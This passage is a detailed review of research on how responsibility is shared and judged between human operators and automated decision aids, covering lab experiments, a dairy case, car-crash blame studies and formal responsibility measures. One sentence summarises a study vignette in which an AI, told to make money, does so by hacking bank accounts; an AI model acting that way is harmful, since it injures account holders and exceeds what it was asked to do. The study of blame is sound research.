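Working conditions probably matter more than these studies could show. Douer and Meyer's students had one simple task, no time pressure and feedback after every click. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people depended more on aids under time pressure and kept using flawed ones to save their attention for other work. An operator with three screens to watch and no feedback might therefore have a much smaller share in the decision than the students did, and that share could easily be below the theoretical value.

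## How users, onlookers and managers judge responsibility

The less accurate students still contributed nearly half of the decision when they worked with the better aid, but they may not have felt that they did. After finishing with each aid, every student in the two laboratory experiments rated six statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). One was about how well the aid could tell intact items from faulty ones, and another was about how well the student could do this alone. Three were about the student's contribution: whether she had used the aid's indications, had relied on them more than on her own ability, and could have done about as well without them. Douer and Meyer reversed the first two of these three ratings, so that a high score always meant a large contribution, and averaged all three to get subjective responsibility. The last statement was about other people: "When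 aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process."

### Users' own ratings

| Experiment | User d'H | Aid | Measured share | Own responsibility (1–7) | Another person's (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | d'A = 1, β = 1 | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 1 | d'A = 2.3, β = 1 | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | d'A = 1, β = 1 | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | d'A = 2.3, β = 1 | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |
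| 2 | 1 | d'A = 2.3, β = 1 | 43% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | d'A = 2.3, β = 0.03 | 85% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Students felt less responsible with the better aid, and the more accurate students felt more responsible than the less accurate ones. Students also felt much more responsible with the aid that almost never missed a defect than with the neutral one.

They rated the low-criterion aid's ability at only 3.6, compared with 5.9 for the neutral aid. The lower rating is wrong as a judgment of sensitivity, because both aids have a d'A of 2.3, but it is reasonable as a judgment of how often the light was right. The low-criterion aid classified only about 61 percent of the items correctly, compared with about 87 percent for the neutral aid.

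The correlation between the six average ratings and the six average measured shares was 0.94, and Douer and Meyer conclude that students judged their own contribution "quite accurately". But a new calculation from the same averages gives a correlation of 0.98 between the ratings and the *theoretical* shares. The ratings therefore matched an ideal user's contribution at least as closely as the students' actual contribution. Six points are too few to say which match is better, but the less accurate students with the better neutral aid gave the lowest ratings even though they kept almost four times the ideal share of the decision. They evidently didn't think they overruled a good aid too often.

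The word "accurately" also needs qualifying, because Douer and Meyer normalised the average ratings and the average shares before comparing them. The usual methods of normalising remove the average level and the spread, leaving only the pattern. A group of students who thought they contributed half as much as they really did, in every condition, would therefore look perfectly accurate.

In the second experiment, the normalised ratings and shares were identical, which Douer and Meyer treat as further evidence of accuracy. However, that experiment had only two conditions, and normalising two numbers removes their level and spread, leaving only which one is larger. If the students had rated their responsibility at 2.3 and 2.4 instead of 2.3 and 4.2, the normalised values would still have matched.

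If 1 on the scale meant no contribution and 7 meant a full one, the students underestimated their share in every condition, by 12 to 32 points. There is no good reason to read the scale that literally, or to assume that the levels of the ratings were accurate. The ratings are good evidence that people can tell which of two arrangements leaves them with more to do.

### Where the ratings came from

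Douer and Meyer ran a *mediation analysis* to find out how students arrived at their ratings. It divides the effect of one variable on another into the part that passes through a third variable and the part that doesn't. They analyzed the effect of the theoretical share on students' ratings, with the measured share as the third variable. If people judge their contribution by watching what they do, most of the effect should pass through the measured share.

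In the first experiment, only about a third of the total effect ran through the measured share. Douer and Meyer then added the students' ratings of the aid's ability and of their own ability as further routes. Ratings of the aid accounted for about 36 percent of the total effect, the measured share for about 20 percent and the students' ratings of themselves for about 15 percent, with the rest unexplained. In the second experiment, ratings of the aid accounted for about 70 percent and the measured share for about 20 percent. Douer and Meyer infer that people mostly judge their contribution by how good the aid seems to be.

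A mediation analysis can't establish this, though it is plausible. The experimenters assigned the aids, so differences between aids did cause differences in ratings, but they didn't assign the students' opinions of the aids. A student who noticed that she had mostly followed the light could have concluded that the aid must be good, in which case the influence would run the other way. The students also gave all these ratings in one sitting, and answers on the same questionnaire tend to correlate for reasons unrelated to the aid. The measured share comes from a record of only 50 clicks, so it contains random error, which generally makes a mediator's role look smaller than it is. In the first experiment, the uncertainty ranges for the aid's perceived quality and the measured share also overlapped.

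A direct test would change people's opinion of an aid without changing the aid. Gall and Stanton (2024) came close in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*. Their 31 participants guided aircraft to safety in a simple air-traffic game with an artificial teammate that suggested routes. The teammate looked like a person or a machine and wore one, two or three stars to show its military rank, but its error rates were the same in every version. Participants accepted more suggestions from the human-like and low-ranking teammates, and took more of the blame when those teams failed. On the ResQu model's logic, someone who accepts more suggestions contributes less, yet these participants felt more to blame, so something other than their contribution must have influenced how they divided the blame.

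### Judging another person

In every condition, students rated another person's responsibility 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than their own. The meaning of this gap is unclear, and Douer and Meyer's own papers describe it differently. The laboratory paper concludes from the normalised averages that people rate others much as they rate themselves. The dairy paper, by Douer and colleagues, cites the same experiments as evidence that people systematically give others more responsibility.

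Neither conclusion is reliable, because the students answered different questions about themselves and about others. The three statements about their own contribution are about how much the student relied on the aid, and none contains the word "responsible". The statement about another person is about whether a human "remains responsible", which many people would take as a question about whose job it is. A student could say, without contradiction, that she had mostly followed the light and that the person at the controls was still responsible for the result.

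People seem to have mixed duty with contribution in their answers. The job was the same with both aids, so a rating of duty alone should not have changed. But the less accurate students' ratings fell from 5.9 with the weaker aid to 4.3 with the better one, almost as much as their ratings of their own contribution.

### Actors and observers

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (online 2020, print 2022), Douer and Meyer made a fairer comparison by asking two people the same questions about the same clicks. They divided 60 engineering students into 30 pairs. One student in each pair, the actor, did the rectangle task with a d'H of 1 and used both neutral aids, one with a d'A of 1 and one with a d'A of 2.3. The other, the observer, sat behind the actor and watched the rectangles, lights, clicks and results. The two were not allowed to talk,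 and afterwards they filled out the questionnaire in different parts of the room.

The actors behaved like the students in the earlier experiments, so having someone watch made no measurable difference. Their share of the decision was 81 percent with the weaker aid and 49 percent with the better one, while the model predicts 69 and 12 percent. Their cutoffs were 1.1 apart with the weaker aid and 1.8 apart with the better one, while the optimal distances were 1.6 and 3.9.

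This experiment also has data that the earlier ones lacked, namely how often people rejected intact and defective items under each color:

| Aid | Light | Defective items rejected | Intact items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| d'A = 1 | Red | 71% | 50% |
| d'A = 1 | Green | 40% | 16% |
| d'A = 2.3 | Red | 85% | 62% |
| d'A = 2.3 | Green | 30% | 10% |

With the better aid, the actors' sensitivity within each color comes to about 0.75. Someone who always weighed the light against the rectangle would stay at 1, and someone who switched between copying the light and ignoring it would drop to about 0.5. Individual actors' sensitivity is probably somewhat higher, because averaging people with different cutoffs lowers the figure. The actors may have mixed the two methods or misjudged some of the heights.

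The rates also indicate whether the mistakes the pairs saw were the actor's or the light's. With the weaker aid, the actors got about 69 of every 100 items right, no more than if they had always followed the light. With the better aid, they got about 81 right, but would have got 87 by always following it. More than half of their errors with the better aid came from overruling the light when it was correct.

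The two roles gave these average ratings:

| Rating (1–7) | Actors, weaker aid | Actors, better aid | Observers, weaker aid | Observers, better aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's ability, if it came first | 3.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Aid's ability, if it came second | 3.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Actor's ability | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Actor's responsibility | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Douer and Meyer expected actors to take on more responsibility with the weaker aid. The actors did, but the difference was 32 points instead of the predicted 57. Douer and Meyer also expected participants in both roles to notice that one aid was better and to rate the actor's responsibility lower with that aid. Both effects were large overall.

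The claim that both roles noticed needs qualifying, given the top row of the table. Observers who had seen only the weaker aid rated it 5.0, and those who had seen only the better aid rated it 5.1. Without a comparison, observers apparently couldn't tell a d'A of 1 from a d'A of 2.3. The actors could, and rated the aids 3.7 and 5.3. Each group had only about 15 people, and Douer and Meyer don't draw attention to this comparison, but it may be the paper's most important result for managers, because they usually know only one system.

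The fourth hypothesis was that actors and observers would both make attribution errors, especially with the weaker aid. Observers would give the actor too much responsibility for bad outcomes, and actors would think the aid was worse than they were, even though the two were equally good. Douer and Meyer report that the results support this hypothesis for the weaker aid.

The part about actors has some support. They rated their own ability at 4.3 and the equally sensitive aid at about 3.7, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Douer and Meyer interpret this as actors blaming the aid for bad outcomes while excusing their own errors. This is an inference from the ability ratings, since the questionnaire had no question about bad outcomes or blame. The inference is reasonable, but the actors could also have underrated the aid because a wrong light is an obvious mistake, whereas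 a person who misjudges a rectangle can tell herself that it was a hard one.

The claim about observers has less support. Observers rated the actors' responsibility higher than the actors did only with the better aid (3.1 against 2.5). With the weaker aid, they rated it slightly lower (4.2 against 4.5), and the average across both aids was nearly the same for the two roles. The statistically reliable result is that observers' ratings differed less between the two aids than actors' ratings did. Observers also thought the actors had relied only slightly more on the better aid, while the actors reported relying on it much more.

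Douer and Meyer conclude that observers took too little account of the aid's ability. The responsibility ratings alone can't establish this, because nobody knows how many points on a seven-point scale should separate a share of 81 percent from a share of 49 percent. The observers' first ratings of the aids are stronger evidence for the conclusion.

Much of the difference may arise because observers could not see why actors agreed with the light. By the rates in the table of clicks, an actor's choice matched the light on about 71 items in 100 with the weaker aid and 85 with the better one, so in both cases an observer saw someone who mostly agreed with it. Only the actor knew how often the light determined her choice and how often it confirmed what she already thought.

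### A tank of milk

The dairy study asked real colleagues and managers about an operator's decision whether to flush a milk tank after an alert or check it first. The alerts come from a sensor in each tank, which sometimes short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator then flushes the tank, detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line starts to turn out green cheese products. To check first, the operator must leave the control room for 15 minutes, climb a ladder and look inside the tank.

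False alerts are very rare. In Douer and colleagues' figures, each tank produces about 4.8 correct alerts a day, while there is about one false alert a month across all 30 tanks. Even when the operator believes that a tank is still full, he has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being right. Flushing anyway then costs an average of about 11 shekels in ruined milk, while checking costs about 748 shekels in lost production, so the operator's computed share of responsibility is zero.

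The researchers then described three incidents to five employees: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. Each judged whether the operator in the story had acted properly and rated his responsibility for the loss from 0 to 100 percent.

In the first incident, an operator on a busy morning flushed a full tank, which cost 10,000 shekels. The shift manager had filled it half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The operator in the study thought his fictional colleague had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility, since the alerts are reliable and many arrive each day. The other four participants held the fictional operator fully responsible. The supervisor and both managers said he should have consulted the shift manager. The production worker said control-room operators are always responsible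 for mistakes that stop the line.

The second incident involved a partly full tank and a loss of 2,000 shekels. Someone had filled the tank some hours earlier, so the alert seemed believable. The supervisor and the managers now held the operator only partly responsible, while the production worker still held him fully responsible. In both stories the operator followed the alert, as the model recommends. The size of the loss and the plausibility of the alert both differed between the stories, so it isn't possible to tell which one made the judgments more lenient.

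In the third case, an operator doubted a correct alert, went to check and found the tank empty. The check delayed production and cost 750 shekels. The operator and the quality assurance manager approved of it. Most of the others also thought he had acted correctly, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still considered him responsible for the delay. These three would hold an operator responsible for the loss whether he followed a false alert or checked a true one.

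*Operator responsibility for outcomes* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2020), the published version of the study, concludes that managers may hold operators responsible when the operators were right to trust the automation. The preprint calls the employees' answers anecdotal, which is fair since they come from one person in each job. It also compares the answers with people's tendency to judge others more harshly than themselves. However, the operator was judging a fictional colleague, not himself, and might have been lenient because he knew better than the others how reliable the alerts were.

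The managers' criticism in the first incident is more reasonable than the computed zero suggests, because the zero applies to an average alert and an operator with an average memory. A tank normally lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is far more likely than most to be false. Given the factory's costs, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13 percent, and someone who knew when the tank was filled might well have put the chance higher. The model also gives the operator only two choices, flushing or climbing the ladder, while the managers had a third in mind, asking a colleague.

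They also knew how the story ended when they made their judgments. The control room gets about 144 of these alerts a day, and false ones cost only about 1.3 shekels per alert on average. A rule to call the shift manager before every flush would hardly be worth the interruptions. The fair complaint is that the operator didn't recognize that the alert was unusual, but the story doesn't make clear whether he knew enough about that tank to do so.

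### Drivers who had no time to react

A much larger study of partly automated cars found similar judgments. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each one of five stories. In every story a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately, but the driver fails to and the car crashes. The driver had either been paying attention or been distracted for a short or longer time. Some distracted drivers had deliberately turned to something else, such as looking for a podcast, while others had let their minds wander to dinner or a holiday.

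Participants held the driver most responsible. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the manufacturer about 56 points lower and the car about 65 points lower. They understood that distraction made it harder for the driver to take over. But those who thought the driver less able to avoid the crash did not blame the driver less, or the manufacturer or the car more. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no clear difference to blame either.

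The participants did not think the crash was unavoidable, though. The published coefficients imply that they rated the attentive driver's ability to deal with the situation at about 75 out of 100 on average, and the distracted driver's at about 40. Beckers and colleagues argue from research on attention that such expectations are too high, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. If so, the participants misjudged what drivers can do, much as the observers misjudged the aids. Of the 250 participants, 201 never or rarely drove a partly automated car.

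The study also can't rule out a small effect of ability. Its uncertainty range for a 50-point drop in perceived ability runs from 11 points less blame to slightly more blame.

The participants' explanations were mostly about duty. They wrote that the driver was supposed to supervise, had chosen to use such a car and should have known from the manual what it required. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, assigned the driver less responsibility. Beckers and colleagues had asked a broad question, "To what extent is each actor responsible for the accident?", so that people could draw on causal, legal, moral or role responsibility. Many participants evidently based their answers on the driver's role.

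Earlier studies that Beckers and colleagues cite found that people do shift blame to the car or its maker when the driver has no means of overriding the car, such as a steering wheel or a button. People therefore seem to care whether the driver has controls, but give less weight to whether anyone could have used them in time. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly found that participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one.

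### Sharing responsibility with AI

Several recent studies examine how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which a total of 1,801 participants judged a morally serious mistake by a two-member team when it was unclear which member was to blame. Participants held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. The proposed explanation is that people see an AI as less autonomous, which leaves the human as the only team member who could properly have chosen otherwise. Participants held themselves less responsible than they held a person called Jo, but both ratings were higher when the partner was an AI.

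In Douer and Meyer's experiments, users felt less responsible when the aid was better, and they had good reason to, but they still overruled it more than they should have. This does not fit well with the common fear, described in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, that users may tell themselves "the system decided" and follow questionable advice without much scrutiny.

How much the AI does also matters. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a 7-point scale, their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 4.4 and then 3.9, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and then 4.8. The ResQu model predicts changes in this direction. But the stories also described how much authority the human had, so the ratings may have followed authority as much as contribution.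 The AI gained more responsibility than the human lost, which suggests that people weren't dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the two.

In other studies, blame depended more on what was done than on whether a human or a machine did it. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human or a machine either followed or broke a norm. Participants put more blame on whichever one broke the norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used a story in which either a person or an AI told the other to make money, and the other decided to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants saw the hacker as the greater cause and as more to blame.

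The finding about who carries out the act is a problem for any operator who has to press the final button. The dairy operator flushes the tank, even if he adds nothing to the decision. An aid that only gives advice rarely carries out the act.

### Mistake or different question

Douer and Meyer compare the managers' and observers' judgments to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character or competence and overlook their circumstances. A manager who sees a ruined tank of milk thinks of a careless operator and doesn't consider the alert's nearly perfect record.

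The ResQu share is the correct answer only to the question of how much the operator adds to the aid, so a judgment about something else isn't an error just because it differs from that share. The five dairy employees had to say how responsible the operator was "for the losses". He was a cause of the losses in the ordinary sense even with a share of zero, because the milk would have survived if he hadn't pressed the button. The managers' answers therefore don't conflict with the calculation even if they were thinking only about causes, and their explanations indicate that they were also thinking about duties.

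The managers may still have been wrong to blame him. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an account by Malle and colleagues in which blame for an unintended outcome depends on the person's obligation and capacity to prevent it. An argument for blame that cites only the obligation is therefore incomplete. This objection applies most strongly to the driver in Beckers and colleagues' study whose mind wandered. That driver didn't choose to be distracted and had less chance of avoiding the crash, but got about as much blame as the driver who was reading the news.

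However, a low ResQu share doesn't prove that someone lacked the capacity to prevent the outcome. The dairy operator could have prevented the loss by climbing the ladder. His excuse is that checking every alert would have cost far more than it saved, so a reasonable operator wouldn't have done it. A driver with no time to react has a different excuse, that nothing she did at that point would have helped. Both could have a share of zero, so a fair judge would want to know which excuse applied.

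Some of the judgments rest on factual errors, as when an observer thinks a poor aid is as able as a good one, or a participant overestimates how quickly a distracted driver can take over. These errors will make the blame less fair, whatever someone believes about duty. The evidence for them is stronger than the evidence that people hold the wrong view of responsibility itself.

None of these studies properly separates the possibilities. Doing so would require an experiment that varies the aid's accuracy while keeping the person's duties the same. Onlookers would watch the same decisions and answer separate questions about whose job it was, how much the person changed the result and whether blame would be fair. If onlookers only misjudge the aid, telling them its accuracy should bring their answers about contribution and blame into line with the facts.

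Douer and Meyer recommend a remedy of this kind, which is to regularly show both users and managers how sensitive the aid and the person are, together with the person's measured share. They haven't tested it, but it would probably help an observer who has only ever seen one aid. Beckers and colleagues' participants already believed that the distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash and blamed the driver anyway, so the remedy may help less when people are judging duty.

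## Responsibility in single events and changing situations

An operator's average share could not have settled how responsible the operator was in any of the dairy incidents, because each involved one alert, one tank and one decision. The inspector's case shows how little an average reveals about an accident. With d'H = 1 and the better light, her theoretical share is 12 percent. Suppose that a defective item gets past her and injures a customer. Even at her best cutoffs, she misses about 490 defective items in every 10,000 items, agreeing with a green light on about 465 of them and overruling a red light on the other 25.

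An investigator would see these two kinds of accident very differently. When the light was green, she and the aid both missed the defect, but when it was red, she passed an item the aid had flagged. The 12 percent figure averages over both kinds. She overruled the aid on 5 percent of the escaped defects but on less than 2 percent of all items, so someone who investigates only accidents will see an unrepresentative sample of her decisions.

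Douer and Meyer begin their 2023 paper with the case of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorized deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and both heads of the equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign in such a case, since anti-fraud systems give many false warnings. They propose two measures that an investigator could use, but they don't work out an answer for UBS.

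### Two measures for one event

Entropy can't be calculated for a single event, because each variable takes only one value and so has no distribution. If the machine acted by itself, as when a car brakes automatically, Douer and Meyer set the person's contribution to zero. When the person chose the action, they separately measure how much of the information came from the person and how reasonable the action was.

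The information measure compares three estimates of the probability of a signal. All three start from the base rate. One adds only the aid's output (p_aid), another adds only what the user observed (p_own), and the last adds both, combined by Bayes' theorem (p_both). The user's share of the information is

Resp = D(p_both, p_aid) / [D(p_both, p_aid) + D(p_both, p_own)]

D is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap at all. When there are only two possible states, it is

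D(p, q) = √{ h((p + q)/2) − [h(p) + h(q)]/2 }

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p. If the user's observation doesn't change the estimate that the aid already supports, p_both equals p_aid and the share is 0. If the aid's output adds nothing to the user's own estimate, the share is 1.

The measure of reasonableness uses the payoffs. For each possible action, one calculates the expected value (EV) from p_both and then takes

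Reasonableness = e^(EV of the chosen action) / e^(EV of the best action)

The best action always scores 100 percent. Douer and Meyer use exponentials so that a tiny advantage for one action doesn't make the other completely unreasonable.

In their example, the user has a d' of 1.5, the aid has a d' of 2.0, and one case in five is a signal. The aid indicates a signal, which on its own implies a 72 percent chance of a signal. But the user observes a value so typical of noise that on its own it implies only a 1 percent chance. Combined, the aid's output and the user's observation imply an 8 percent chance. The user overrules the aid, and the case turns out to be a signal. Douer and Meyer calculate that the user supplied 79 percent of the information and that the decision was fully reasonable, despite the bad outcome and the aid's better detection ability.

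### A short item under a red light

The inspector's hardest decisions are about short items that get a red light, such as one that is 9 centimetres long. The rest of this example is a new calculation from Douer and Meyer's formulas.

| Evidence | Chance that the item is defective |
|---|---|
| Base rate only | 40% |
| Base rate and red light | 82% |
| Base rate and length | 13% |
| All of it | 51% |

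The distance from the combined estimate is 0.29 for the light and 0.36 for the length, so her share of the information is 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.36), or about 45 percent.

If she follows the light and rejects the item, she gains an expected 0.02 points or so, and if she accepts it, she loses an expected 0.53. Rejecting is therefore the better choice and fully reasonable, while accepting has a reasonableness score of e^(−0.55), or 58 percent. The students in the laboratory might well have accepted the item, because their average cutoff after a red light was about 9.5 centimetres.

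Her share of the information varies widely between items. It is 18 percent for a red item of 11 centimetres and zero for one of 10.5 centimetres, a length equally likely for defective and intact items. At 8.3 centimetres, where she should overrule the light, it is 59 percent.

The inspector's 45 percent share for the 9-centimetre item doesn't depend on what she did, because the formula doesn't include her click. The calculation assumes that she combined the evidence in the best way. An inspector who never looked at the item and copied the light would also have a 45 percent share, although none of the information she used was her own. The share measures how much the evidence available to the human and to the automation mattered. To find out whether the inspector used her own evidence, an investigator would have to ask her or look at how she treated similar items.

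For the same reason, the information share would be a poor basis for dividing damages. Douer and Meyer refer to *comparative responsibility*, a legal doctrine that divides responsibility for damages among parties in proportion to their contributions. A court that used the information share would charge the inspector 45 percent of the damages whether she had followed the light or ignored it.

The reasonableness measure does take account of what she did, but its result depends on the unit of the payoffs, a flaw that Douer and Meyer don't mention. If the factory counted in tenths of a point, every payoff would be ten times as large, and the reasonableness of accepting the item would drop from 58 to 0.4 percent, although nothing about the decision had changed. The same problem arises with the dairy operator who checked a correct alert. For an average alert, checking costs about 737 shekels more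 than flushing. The reasonableness of his decision is practically zero with payoffs in shekels and 48 percent with payoffs in thousands of shekels.

Douer and Meyer found that nearly all their reasonableness values were close to 0 or 100 percent and attributed this to the exponential function, but their payoffs of 10 and 20 points are just as responsible. The measure needs a parameter that sets how large a loss must be to count as unreasonable, and someone would have to justify its value. Without one, the measure reliably shows which action was better but not how bad the other one was.

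### Whether another action would have changed the outcome

A different way to judge a single event is to ask what would have happened if someone had acted otherwise. Chockler and Halpern do this in *Responsibility and Blame*, using *structural equations* to state how each variable in a situation depends on the others. In their measure, mentioned earlier, an act's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act pivotal. An act that isn't a cause of the outcome gets zero.

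The degrees aren't shares of a fixed total. In the unanimous committee of five, where each member has a degree of one third, they add up to more than 1.

In the inspector's equations, her click decides what happens to the item and depends on the item's length and the color of the light. Suppose she uses her best cutoffs and rejects the 9-centimetre item. Her click has a degree of 1 for the rejection, since the other click would have reversed it. The light also has a degree of 1, because she would have accepted an item of this length under a green light.

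Now suppose she uses the students' cutoffs (9.5 centimetres after red and 11.5 after green) and accepts the item. Her click again has a degree of 1. But the red light has a degree of 0 for the acceptance, because she would also accept after a green light any item that she accepts after a red one.

| 9-centimetre item, red light | She follows it and rejects | She overrules it and accepts |
|---|---|---|
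| Her share of the information | 45% | 45% |
| Reasonableness, in points | 100% | 58% |
| Structural degree of her click | 1 | 1 |
| Structural degree of the light | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that her decision is wrong | 49% | 51% |

The structural measure distinguishes an inspector who overruled the aid from one who went along with it. The difference appears in the light's degree, since the inspector's own click always gets a 1. If the measure is applied to her look at the item instead of her click, an inspector who copies every light gets zero, because she ignores the item's length.

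The degree of responsibility depends on how one writes the equations. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's degree is 1/2 in a model that includes only the throws and the bottle. It rises to 1 in a model that adds which rock hit, unless one rules out the odd possibility that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. Two experts could therefore agree about everything that happened and still report different degrees of responsibility to a court.

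### Douer and Meyer's objections

Douer and Meyer object that this measure is deterministic and looks back at known actions. They also argue that people and machines mostly perform joint, interdependent functions, rather than being full substitutes, either of which could do the whole job, or full complements, each useless without the other.

The objection about looking back does not apply when the question is about a past event. The objection about interdependence is also weak, because a structural equation can describe any kind of dependence, including a cutoff that changes with the color of a light.

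Chockler and Halpern answer much of the complaint about determinism in their own paper by defining a *degree of blame*, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the person knew before acting. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner. Only one marksman has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

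The inspector who accepts the 9-centimetre item faces a 51 percent chance that it is defective, so her degree of blame for letting a defect through is 0.51. If she had wrongly thought the light was worthless, her degree of blame would be only 0.13. Chockler and Halpern note that a court might prefer to judge blame by what a person should have known. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor believed, but high given what anyone could have learned by checking the medical literature. If the factory had told the inspector how good the light was, 0.51 would be the fairer number.

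The structural approach can also give designers an average over future events. At the inspector's best cutoffs, a different light color would have changed her click on about 92 percent of all items. If she tapes over the light, this figure correctly drops to zero, while her share of responsibility under the ResQu measure is still 94 percent.

Douer and Meyer's objection partly holds, because structural degrees can't divide one outcome into a human part and a machine part, as they wanted. The degree of blame also ignores payoffs. If the inspector rejects the 9-centimetre item, her degree of blame for scrapping an intact item is 0.49. This is almost the same as the 0.51 for accepting a defective item if she accepts it, although the penalty for that error is twice as large. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions. An investigator would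 also need something like the reasonableness measure.

Later work accounts for chance more fully, so the counterfactual approach in general is no longer well described as "deterministic". *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) tests a measure in which responsibility for a past outcome comes from taking the risk of not avoiding it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies counterfactual reasoning to groups of agents whose actions have uncertain results. It also studies agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they might incur.

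In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that the existing structural measures rely on actual probabilities. They argue that AI should be judged by what it ought to have considered. In the systems they study, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They call a bad outcome avoidable if a person working alone would have got it right, and inevitable otherwise. For avoidable outcomes, they hold the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible. For inevitable outcomes, they hold the person responsible if the AI flagged the case. If it didn't, they hold the AI and the designer responsible, reasoning that the AI should have asked for help even though this wouldn't have changed the outcome.

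This rule assigns duties more than it measures contribution, and it is hard on the person, who is responsible even for flagged cases that nobody could have got right. It also doesn't fit the inspector's situation well. The AI's answer to a flagged case may mislead a person who would have been right alone. That error is avoidable by definition, but the rule's explanation, that the AI should have flagged the case, doesn't apply because the AI did flag it.

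### What predicts people's judgments

These measures are proposals for how to assign responsibility, and people may assign it differently. This matters for inquiries because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* points out.

The structural measure has some support as a description of people's judgments. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of players counted triangles and participants then rated each player's responsibility for the outcome. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings better than either a simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right answer. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) claims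 only that the measure matches people's judgments qualitatively.

What is normal is also known to affect what people call a cause, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes this into account. If an inspector follows nearly every red light, the one she overruled would stand out. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues) combines judgments about causes with judgments about what an action reveals about the person.

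In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which a woman and her AI driving assistant shared control of a car and failed to reach her workplace on time. She knew about road closures, the AI had data on which streets were congested, and neither had information about accidents. At some point the AI asked whether they should switch control for the rest of the trip, and she decided.

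The commutes came in pairs that differed in only one detail of the map, which determined whether the opposite decision would have got them there on time. When the opposite decision would have worked, participants rated the woman's responsibility about 6.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. The uncertainty range runs from slightly below zero to about 14 points, so this is only moderate evidence that the alternative outcome affected their ratings. Participants also held her more responsible when her decision was wrong given what she knew at the time. The AI's average rating was lower than hers and was the same whether she had decided well or badly.

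Tsirtsis and colleagues' model predicts the human's responsibility from how likely the opposite decision was to succeed and how much one would have expected the human to make it. The model calculates this expectation with the same kind of exponential formula as Douer and Meyer's reasonableness measure, but with an extra parameter, which Tsirtsis and colleagues set to 8.

The counterfactual model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with people's average ratings of the woman, compared with 0.38 for a simple model that counted only how long she had been driving. For average ratings of the AI, driving time alone did better, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64 for the counterfactual model, though these ratings didn't vary much between commutes.

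The averages hide a lot of disagreement among participants. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested six models on each participant separately, driving time best predicted how 21 of the 50 rated the woman's responsibility, a simpler model that used only the expectation was best for 11, and the full model was best for only three. The full model predicted best overall, but its lead over a version without the interaction between the two quantities was about as large as the error in that lead. People apparently don't share a single method for judging responsibility, so an investigator can't assume that a formula that fits the average will match a given manager's or juror's judgment.

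There were only 16 commutes, and all of them ended in failure. Driving time also has no counterpart in the inspector's job, because she makes every final decision. The finding that carries over best is that people judged the human partly by whether their choice was sensible at the time. Douer and Meyer's reasonableness measure is closer to this judgment than their information share is.

### Decisions that change over time

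An item stays the same while an inspector examines it, but a ship's officer sees an approaching vessel more clearly every minute. Douer and Meyer left such changing situations to future work, including the question of how decision time affects people's dependence on the aid.

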